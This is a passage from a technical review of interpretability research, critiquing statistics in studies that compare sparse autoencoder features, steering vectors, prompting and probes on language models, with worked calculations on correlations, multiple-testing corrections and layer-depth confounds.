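The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which an output gets when all three ratings are 1. The SAEs averaged 0.133 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.142 on Gemma-2-9B, so at least 83% of the outputs on each model must have scored zero. A typical SAE's steering score depends on a few dozen successes among 500 outputs.

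Both scores use the same descriptions. If a description is wrong, the judge will predict activations badly and will also look for the wrong concept in the steered text. Such errors can make the two scores correlate even if understandable features are no easier to steer with. Some descriptions are also too vague to steer towards, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". The choice of descriptions can matter a great deal. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that labelling features differently raised SAE steering to the level of a fine-tuning baseline.

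### A rank correlation of 0.298

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs thus steers better about 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 71%), compared with 50% by chance.

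Assuming that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution gives a rough estimate of variance explained. The Pearson correlation would be sin(πτ/2), or 0.45, and R² would be about 0.20. The ends of the interval give R² values of 0.06 and 0.37, both above the 0.017 that Hase and colleagues found for causal tracing at layer 6 of GPT-J. The comparison favors the SAE scores, though, because an average over 100 features contains much less noise than a measurement on one fact.

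Wang and colleagues call the relation "relatively weak" and conclude that interpretability is an insufficient proxy for steering. That is fair advice for someone choosing between two SAEs, since going by the score would mean picking the worse one about a third of the time. The result does not show how interpretability relates to steering among the features within one SAE, where the relation could be stronger, weaker or even negative.

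### Sparsity as a possible confound

The study also compared SAEs in matched groups. The group sizes show that each group fixes one design choice and lets the other two vary, although Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as varying one choice while holding the others fixed. For example, a group with the same architecture contains 18 SAEs, from three models and six sparsity levels, rather than the six it would contain if only sparsity varied.

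| What the SAEs in a group share | Groups | SAEs per group | Average τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 5 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Sparsity level | 6 | 15 | 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Model | 3 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.46 |

The three averages have a mean of 0.25, close to the original 0.298, but this is weak evidence that confounds matter little. Sparsity still varies within the architecture groups and the model groups, so it could be producing the correlation there. In the groups that hold sparsity fixed, the average τ is lowest and its interval includes zero. The intervals are also crude. The one for models runs exactly from the lowest of its three τs to the highest, because the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, had only three values to resample.

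Sparsity is a plausible confound because, as Karvonen and colleagues warn, many SAE evaluations correlate strongly with it. For the interpretability score, part of the correlation may be arithmetic. At an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If its activations were independent across tokens, about 6% of random 21-token passages would contain at least one. At an L0 of 820, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens, and 66% of passages would contain an activation. The judge then has to predict many activations that may be weak or incidental. The true shares are probably lower, because real activations cluster and SAEBench excludes the very weakest, but the test still changes with sparsity.

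The sparsity groups are not a clean test either, because they mix three models. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* post (2024) cautions that most of the benchmark's measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. A better analysis would compare only SAEs that share both a model and a sparsity level, which would leave 18 groups of five SAEs, or 180 pairs.

### Correcting fourteen subgroup tests

The matched groups give 14 correlations. The table lists them from smallest to largest p-value, along with the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for each rank k, 0.05 × k/14.

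| k | Group | τ | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.458 | 0.0008 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | L0 ≈ 50 | 0.543 | 0.0034 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | JumpReLU | 0.425 | 0.0160 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.0166 | 0.0143 |
| 5 | TopK | 0.386 | 0.0272 | 0.0179 |
| 6 | ReLU | 0.360 | 0.0392 | 0.0214 |
| 7 | BatchTopK | 0.320 | 0.0712 | 0.0250 |
| 8 | L0 ≈ 80 | 0.352 | 0.0740 | 0.0286 |
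| 9 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.218 | 0.0980 | 0.0321 |
| 10 | Gated | −0.203 | 0.2577 | 0.0357 |
| 11 | L0 ≈ 520 | −0.219 | 0.2837 | 0.0393 |
| 12 | L0 ≈ 320 | 0.181 | 0.3673 | 0.0429 |
| 13 | L0 ≈ 160 | 0.181 | 0.3821 | 0.0464 |
| 14 | L0 ≈ 820 | −0.048 | 0.8484 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six groups are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05/14, or 0.0036, which leaves only Qwen-2.5-3B and the sparsest SAEs significant. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves the same two, because none of the larger p-values meets the threshold for its rank. The sparsest group passes Bonferroni very narrowly, and Wang and colleagues estimated the p-values by randomly shuffling the steering scores, so a repeat run could put that group's p-value above the threshold.

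A group that fails the correction may still have a correlation, since the groups are small and 11 of the 14 τs are positive. The corrected results give less support for the claim that the strength of the link depends on architecture, sparsity and model, because that claim requires testing the differences between groups. The largest difference in τ between sparsity levels is 0.76, between L0s of 50 and 520. It is about 2.9 standard errors, but it is also the largest of 15 possible differences. The general decline in τ as L0 rises is worth testing on new SAEs, especially because Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical L0 range. The three levels in that range have an average τ of 0.36.

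In the October 2025 preprint, the subgroup confidence intervals are mislabelled. For the sparsest group, with a τ of 0.543, the interval runs from −0.371 to 0.371 and so excludes its own estimate. All 14 intervals are centred close to zero, whatever the τ. They are null ranges, which show where τ would usually fall if no relation existed. With n SAEs and no ties, the standard deviation of τ under that assumption is:

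√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For 18 SAEs this is 0.173, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a range of ±0.34. The preprint's intervals for groups of 18 extend 0.33 to 0.35 on either side of zero. The formula also matches the intervals for groups of 15 (±0.38) and 30 (±0.25). Six of the τs lie outside these null ranges, but a reader who mistook the ranges for confidence intervals would think every group was compatible with no correlation. The published version, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), instead has bootstrap intervals around each τ, such as 0.16 to 0.87 for the sparsest group.

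### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Many SAE features do little when researchers amplify them. To find the ones that do more, Wang and colleagues introduced Δ Token Confidence, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. They give the model the opening words "From my experience," and record the probability of the most likely next token, first normally and then with the feature amplified tenfold:

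Δ Token Confidence = log(p_normal / p_amplified)

If amplifying the feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the result is log(0.4), or −0.92. Values far from zero mean the feature has a strong effect.

Selecting such features raised the average steering scores to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. An earlier method, which selects features by their "output score", reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the earlier method, but the improvements calculated from these scores are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The 52.52 is a difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over unselected features. On Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the new method gained 146% and the earlier one 75%.

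Even the corrected figure may be too favourable. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets from both ends of the Δ Token Confidence ranking, some with only one feature. They measured how well each subset steered and kept the best, so part of the gain may come from selecting the highest of several noisy results. Repeating this selection with random subsets of the same sizes would show how large that part is.

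After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224. The preprint had reported −0.069, but for the percentage gain over the same SAE's unselected score. Using percentage gain makes a negative correlation more likely. If two SAEs start at 0.10 and 0.20 and both reach 0.30, they gain 200% and 50%. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so they would tend to show smaller percentage gains even if all the SAEs reached the same score.

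The drop from 0.298 to 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Both estimates come from the same SAEs, so the proper test would resample the SAEs and recalculate the difference each time. Even if the drop is real, it gives little support to the claim, made in both versions, that for the most effective features "interpretability is at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental".

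Selecting features can by itself remove a correlation between interpretability and steering performance if the selection measure is closely related to steering performance. Suppose that 40 of 100 features strongly affect the output in SAE A, compared with 20 of 100 in the less interpretable SAE B, and that each of these features gets a steering score of 0.5 while the rest get 0. Before selection, A averages 0.20 and B averages 0.10, so the more interpretable SAE also steers better. If a researcher keeps only the five features with the strongest effects in each SAE, both average 0.50 and interpretability no longer predicts steering performance.

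After selection, the two scores also cover different sets of features. The interpretability score is still an average over 100 features, while the steering score comes from only the selected few. With five features, the steering score depends on 25 outputs instead of 500, which makes it noisier. A better test would use the interpretability scores of the selected features and fix the subset size in advance.

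The result is still useful for choosing an SAE. Δ Token Confidence needs only two short runs of the model per feature, and once someone has used it, also knowing an SAE's average interpretability doesn't clearly improve the choice. Other predictors also don't need descriptions, such as the one in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which uses the geometry of the SAE's feature directions.

### How noise weakens a correlation

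Noise in either score makes a correlation look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation. The classical formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that comes from stable differences between the things measured. A perfectly repeatable score has a reliability of 1, and pure noise has a reliability of 0.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues estimated the reliability of interpretability scores for single features in two models. Detection, one of their four measures, is close to SAEBench's test. Its reliability was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other when they drew a new random sample of activating passages, but 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the descriptions. The ten highest-scoring features from one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest from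 another, so choosing individual features by this score is close to choosing at random.

Suppose interpretability and steering have a true correlation of 0.5 across features, and the steering score has a reliability of 0.7 and the interpretability score 0.18. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.18 × 0.7), or about 0.18, and R² would fall from 25% to 3%, so a researcher could easily dismiss a substantial relation.

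This problem is smaller for the 90 SAEs because each score averages 100 features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were stable under most changes. But the differences between SAEs are small too, and architecture accounts for at most 11% of the variation in scores. Small differences are also a problem for steering. Even if an SAE's 500 outputs were independent, a steering score of 0.133 would have a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.022. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering scores of the five architectures range only from 0.117 to 0.142.

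Noise alone would therefore make 0.298 an underestimate. But the formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, and here both scores use the same descriptions, which may push the correlation up. To estimate the two effects, researchers could score each SAE again with new features and passages, and write separate descriptions for the two tests. The results would help settle whether understandable SAEs steer better, but they would not help someone choosing between SAEs today, who has only the noisy score.

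### Scoring without reading the description

Noise makes a score less reliable, but even a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked whether simple rules could do well on interpretability tests without using the descriptions.

The clearest case is a test called fuzzing. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the feature's description. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks only the more strongly active tokens. In the others, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, usually a larger number. For a set of GPT-2 features, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6.

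A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passages that activate the feature and the accuracy on passages that do not, so guessing gives 0.5. Chen had to supply this rule with the number of marks in the non-activating passages. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a rule without that information still scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of Gemma features, the results were too uncertain to establish that this second rule outperformed the language models.

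None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, fell by only 0.001. Chen also tested whether a related shortcut, based on where the feature is most active in a passage, changes the ranking of features, and found no clear sign that it does. It is unknown how well that test would detect a real change in ranking. Chen concludes that we can learn little about a description from the level of such a score, but that published rankings have not been shown to be wrong.

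The mark-counting rule does not apply to the scores that Wang and colleagues used, because SAEBench shows its passages without marks. On unmarked passages, Jev, a commercial model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the right descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so this kind of test can depend on what the description says. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) also gives some support to the SAEBench scores. It reports a Spearman correlation above 0.7 between SAEBench results and a measure that uses no language model as a judge, although the two could agree partly because both vary with sparsity.

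SAEBench's test has its own shortcut, which is to answer "none". Under the rough calculation above, this answer would be right on about 67% of passages at an L0 of 50, but on only 24% at an L0 of 820. Because the shortcut works better for sparser SAEs, it could change the ranking rather than just raise every score equally. It could also add to the correlation with steering if sparser SAEs also steer better. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the broader problem that such scores mix a feature's interpretability with the quality of the description and of the judge.

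Chen recommends reporting each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A regression that predicts steering should include that rule's score, L0 and the model as predictors before adding the interpretability score.

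## Sparse autoencoder features compared with simple baselines

The 90 SAEs in the previous section were compared only with one another. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball can just ask it to, so an SAE feature is useful for this only if it works better than asking or some other simple method. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered model doesn't test this.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses results from Li and colleagues to illustrate the problem. They amplified a sentiment circuit in Gemma-2-2B and used four prompts to test how well the model classified sentences as positive or negative. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and here runs from 0 to 100.

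| Prompt | F1, no intervention | F1, circuit amplified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| 3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

Amplifying the circuit gains 37 points with the weakest prompt but only 3 with the strongest. Switching from the weakest prompt to the strongest gains 41 points without the need to find a circuit. Each score is an average of three runs, and the survey does not report their spread, so even the 3-point gain is uncertain.

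### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with several alternatives on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features from the website Neuronpedia, so each concept has a feature that is supposed to match it.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method scores how strongly a text expresses the concept. In steering, it has to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The steering score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, which Wang and colleagues later used for their 90 SAEs. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept.

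For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this goes before the user's instruction. Most of the other alternatives learn from up to 144 example texts per concept, half of which express the concept. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train only a small number of added parameters. The difference-of-means method steers along the difference between the average activations on texts that express the concept and texts that don't. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction per concept for both tasks.

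The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | Detection | Steering | Concepts on which it steers better than the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
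| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs at steering. The difference of means also outscored the SAEs, but by much less, and mainly at the earlier layer of each model. In Gemma-2-9B, its lead was 0.131 at layer 20 and 0.018 at layer 31.

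Wu and colleagues concede that poor descriptions account for part of the SAEs' low scores. To correct for this, they used the example texts to choose the feature that best detects each concept. The SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering didn't improve. Linear probes had nearly the best detection score and still steered worse than the SAEs, so a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it steers. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914.

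AxBench favours prompting in one respect, because every concept can be named in a sentence and the models were trained to follow instructions. Many of its instructions also leave little room for an unrelated concept, which makes steering harder. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) avoided this second problem with 210 open-ended prompts, such as one that introduces a haiku. Across four models, prompting still did better than the interpretability methods once the text had to stay coherent. For simple topics, SAEs also did worse than the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output matrix to an activation to see which tokens score highest.

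### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, put much of the SAEs' poor result down to the choice of features. People usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but amplifying the feature may have a different effect. Their output score measures this effect in four steps:

1. Use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most.
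2. Give the model the opening words "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and multiply its probability by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without amplification.

V is so large that the multiplier is close to 1 for any likely token. The score is therefore roughly the probability the model assigns to one of the feature's own tokens when the feature is amplified. A feature for hair scored 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature that activates on the word "primary" scored almost zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school".

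Arad and colleagues first measured success by counting how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in the steered text. Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the count, but this is partly circular, because the output score uses the same tokens. A test on AxBench's concepts avoids the circularity. It also compares features from the same layer, which matters because high output scores occur mostly in later layers. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

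| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, and at layer 31 they rank SAEs above every other method that works on the model's activations. But their SAE scores were already higher before they removed any features. At layer 31, that initial difference accounts for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. Selecting features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31.

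Several changes could explain the higher starting point. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a new sample of instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging the ratings first always gives a score at least as high. For example, if one answer is rated 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 1 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 1, both answers score 0 under AxBench's method because each has a zero rating, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for all three, and a score of 1.

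The scores for the other methods come from AxBench, which used the old judge, instructions and averaging method. ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher under the new conditions, so the ranking at layer 31 is unreliable.

Selecting features also makes the comparison uneven. Each concept in this test comes with one feature, so removing a weak feature removes its concept from the SAE average, while the averages for the other methods still cover every concept. Someone who needs a particular concept can't swap it for an easier one. A fairer test would score the other methods on only the remaining concepts, or find a replacement feature for each lost concept.

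Choosing features by how closely their activations track a behaviour doesn't reliably find the best ones for steering either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores gave suboptimal steering.

### Labelling features with Stack Exchange tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written feature descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each feature's activity predicts each tag. After dropping rare tags and any features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and labeled each matched feature with its tag.

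According to posts on several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, but prompting with the same labels still did better overall. The gap in the concept rating had mostly closed, so the remaining shortfall must be mainly in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | *Steering LLMs?* |
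|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of features | Neuronpedia descriptions | The same, keeping only high output scores | Best matches to Stack Exchange tags |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Steering strength | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 20 for each feature |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 10, newly drawn | 20 |
| Judge | A GPT-4o model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A GPT-4o model |
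| Harmonic mean | For each answer | After averaging the ratings | For each answer |
| Best SAE results | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.55 | Near LoRA's 0.58 to 0.60 |
| New prompting results | Yes | No | Yes, still ahead of SAEs |

Jørgensen and Hansen state that AxBench used the same steering strength for every feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. Nor does a more lenient evaluation, since 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about the same as AxBench had reported. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it.

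The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because LoRA's score comes from different concepts and layers. Keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts that the SAE represents well. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels than with Neuronpedia's, so LoRA might have too. An attempt to repeat the steering result on Llama-3.1-8B failed.

The two replies make it likely that AxBench understated what well-chosen SAE features can do, but neither shows those features beating prompting. In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured the gain of many methods over no steering, and prompting still had the largest gain on both Gemma models, 0.785 on the smaller and 1.062 on the larger. A prompt is therefore the better starting point for anyone who wants a model to bring up a concept they can name. Steering may be more useful where a prompt is unlikely to work, as when Anthropic's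 researchers wanted a model to stop recognising tests, but AxBench doesn't cover such cases.

### Adding SAEs to a set of probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the model's raw activations.

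With 113 tasks, SAE probes will probably win a few by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether someone who already has the baselines would gain by adding SAE probes, a test they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train all the baselines, choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the set, choose again on the validation data, and record the test result of the new choice.
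3. Subtract the first test result from the second.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.88 on validation and 0.91 on test. A researcher who picks the better method from the test results would report a gain of 0.01. The quiver test picks by validation score, as a practitioner would have to, so it keeps the baseline and records no gain. If the SAE probe instead scores 0.92 on validation and 0.89 on test, the quiver test picks the probe and records a loss of 0.01. Picking from the test results can never show a loss, because adding a method can't lower the maximum, so even a useless method will seem to help on average.

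With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result fell slightly. The average did not improve with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When the training labels contain errors or the test texts are of a different kind, validation data are no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Again, they found no advantage for the SAE probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

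The quiver test is slightly biased against SAEs, because adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck. But Kantamneni and colleagues used test results when choosing the SAE settings, which slightly favours SAEs. SAEs also did worse than the baselines in a direct comparison without the quiver procedure.

The strength of the baselines also affected the results. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6% when they used every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the baselines a good way to use every token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. The paper gives the sample as 60 datasets, but these percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop reflects only a few datasets.

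One result seems more favourable to SAEs, but only on part of a dataset. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a vote among three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the ones whose labels the vote agreed with. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a case where SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code.

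### What an average can hide

Even with a fair baseline, an intervention that works on only some inputs can have a positive average effect. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example in which an SAE feature seemed important for completing sentences with the right one of two names, but played a part only when the names came in a particular order. The average can also be positive when the intervention moves some inputs in the wrong direction. If steering shifts 60% of inputs by 3 points in the intended direction and 40% by 2 points in the wrong direction, the average effect is still a gain of 1 point.

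Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions. They steered with differences between average activations and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed with steering strength. In several datasets, steering shifted the preference away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. In some datasets, much of the variation in steering's effect depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though the training examples were balanced.

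Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this up on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the two models in the earlier study. Steering vectors built from seven types of prompt all had a positive average effect, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain this, because these experiments used 250, and Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that about 150 give a stable vector for most datasets.

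A significance test on the mean would not reveal the problem. If the effects in a dataset are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, their mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 test questions, as in this study, that is 9.6 standard errors, so the p-value would be tiny. The forum post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, but warns that testing one explanation of the variance after another starts to look like p-hacking.

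A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, since it may be small compared with the model's original preference. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard steering strengths. A much higher strength shifted almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

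Braun and colleagues could partly predict which datasets would produce effective steering vectors. Steering worked better when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated. All the vectors acted at layer 13, so depth can't explain these links. Within a single method, how clearly a behaviour shows up in the activations therefore helps predict how well it can be steered. AxBench instead compared different methods, and found that those that detected concepts best were not the ones that steered best.

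Averages in AxBench are also weak evidence about which method works better for a single concept. The difference of means had a 45% higher average steering score than the SAEs, but it did better on only 58.7% of concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept therefore has reason to try both.

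## Predicting steering success when layer depth is a confound

Braun and colleagues steered at only one layer. Usually people also have to choose the layer, and a predictor that compares layers is useful only if it predicts success better than the layer number alone. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a predictor that needs no training. In Gemma-2-2B, the predictor's rank correlation with the effect of steering was 0.777, which fell to 0.507 after controlling for layer. But that control removes only part of the influence of depth, so the predictor may add much less than 0.507 suggests.

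### How depth produces a correlation

Any property that changes steadily with depth can produce the kind of spurious correlation seen in the invented data for twelve components. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give results that show how strong such a correlation can be. They steered three models at ten depths along differences between average activations. For truthfulness, they measured how far steering widened the gap in likelihood between true and false answers. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones. Their results imply these rank correlations between depth and the effect of steering:

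| Model | Truthfulness: ρ with depth | Truthfulness: best depth | Sentiment: ρ with depth | Sentiment: best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.38 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.08 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A measure that rose from layer to layer would have predicted the success of sentiment steering in Qwen with a ρ of 0.99, even if it had nothing to do with sentiment. The same measure would have been useless for predicting the success of truthfulness steering. These trends across layers are approximate because Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength at each layer to produce a small side effect on unrelated text, and the size of that side effect differed between layers.

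Other properties also change with depth, such as the size of the activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes two findings that shrank after a correction. In one, a published measure of fragility differed between late and early layers by a factor of 7 to 15, but by a factor of only about 2 after the activations were put on a common scale.

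The second finding came from comparing how Llama and OLMo models respond when a researcher adds harmful content to their activations or removes it. At layer 16, the two models differed by 1.03 on a measure of the asymmetry between adding and removing, but whether Llama would refuse was already determined by that layer. At layer 12, where removing the content still affected both models, the difference was 0.26. The same layer number can therefore correspond to different stages of processing in different models.

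### The logit lens as a predictor

A language model's last step turns the activations from its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It rescales the activations and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to the activations of an earlier layer:

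p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ, norm for the rescaling, and W_U for the unembedding matrix. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are a guess at what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method assumes earlier layers already store a concept along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption makes the method unreliable in early layers, and it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

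Billa measures the logit lens's accuracy at each layer as the share of prompts for which it ranks the correct answer first among roughly 256,000 tokens. For "Paris is the capital of", the correct answer is "France". Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. On arithmetic prompts, lens accuracy is zero through layer 19 and 0.004 at layer 20. It then rises to 0.264, 0.545 and 0.686 before falling to 0.643 and 0.573 in the last two layers. The other four families of prompts also start at zero and rise late.

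To measure steering, Billa chose one answer in each family, such as "Spanish" in geography. At every layer, Billa took the difference of means between prompts with that answer and the family's other prompts, steered the other prompts with it, and recorded how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

| Family | Prompts with the chosen answer | Spearman's ρ | Partial r, controlling for layer | p-value of partial r |
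|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word transform | 4 | 0.871 | 0.809 | < 0.0001 |
| Sequence | 10 | 0.814 | 0.869 | < 0.0001 |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 0.719 | 0.688 | < 0.001 |
| Analogy | 3 | 0.866 | 0.647 | 0.001 |
| Geography | 56 | 0.758 | 0.372 | 0.067 |
| All five pooled | – | 0.777 | 0.507 | < 10⁻⁹ |

The 0.777 is a rank correlation and the 0.507 is a Pearson correlation, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of the control. For sequences, the controlled correlation is higher than the uncontrolled one. Lens accuracy accounts for 26% of the remaining variation in the pooled data, 14% in geography and 76% in sequences (the squares of the partial correlations). The pooled figure is lower than those of four families, perhaps because the families differ in how strongly they respond to steering at any layer. Two of the steering directions are based on only three or four prompts, although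 Billa's own guidelines include a warning that fewer than ten may not give a clean direction.

The same table in Billa's paper shows that a high correlation across layers can mean little. Billa measured how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change to the activations. This measure does not test for the answer, yet its rank correlation with the effect of steering was −0.990 for arithmetic, compared with 0.719 for lens accuracy. Amplification was also the stronger predictor for sequences and analogies.

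### What the depth controls leave open

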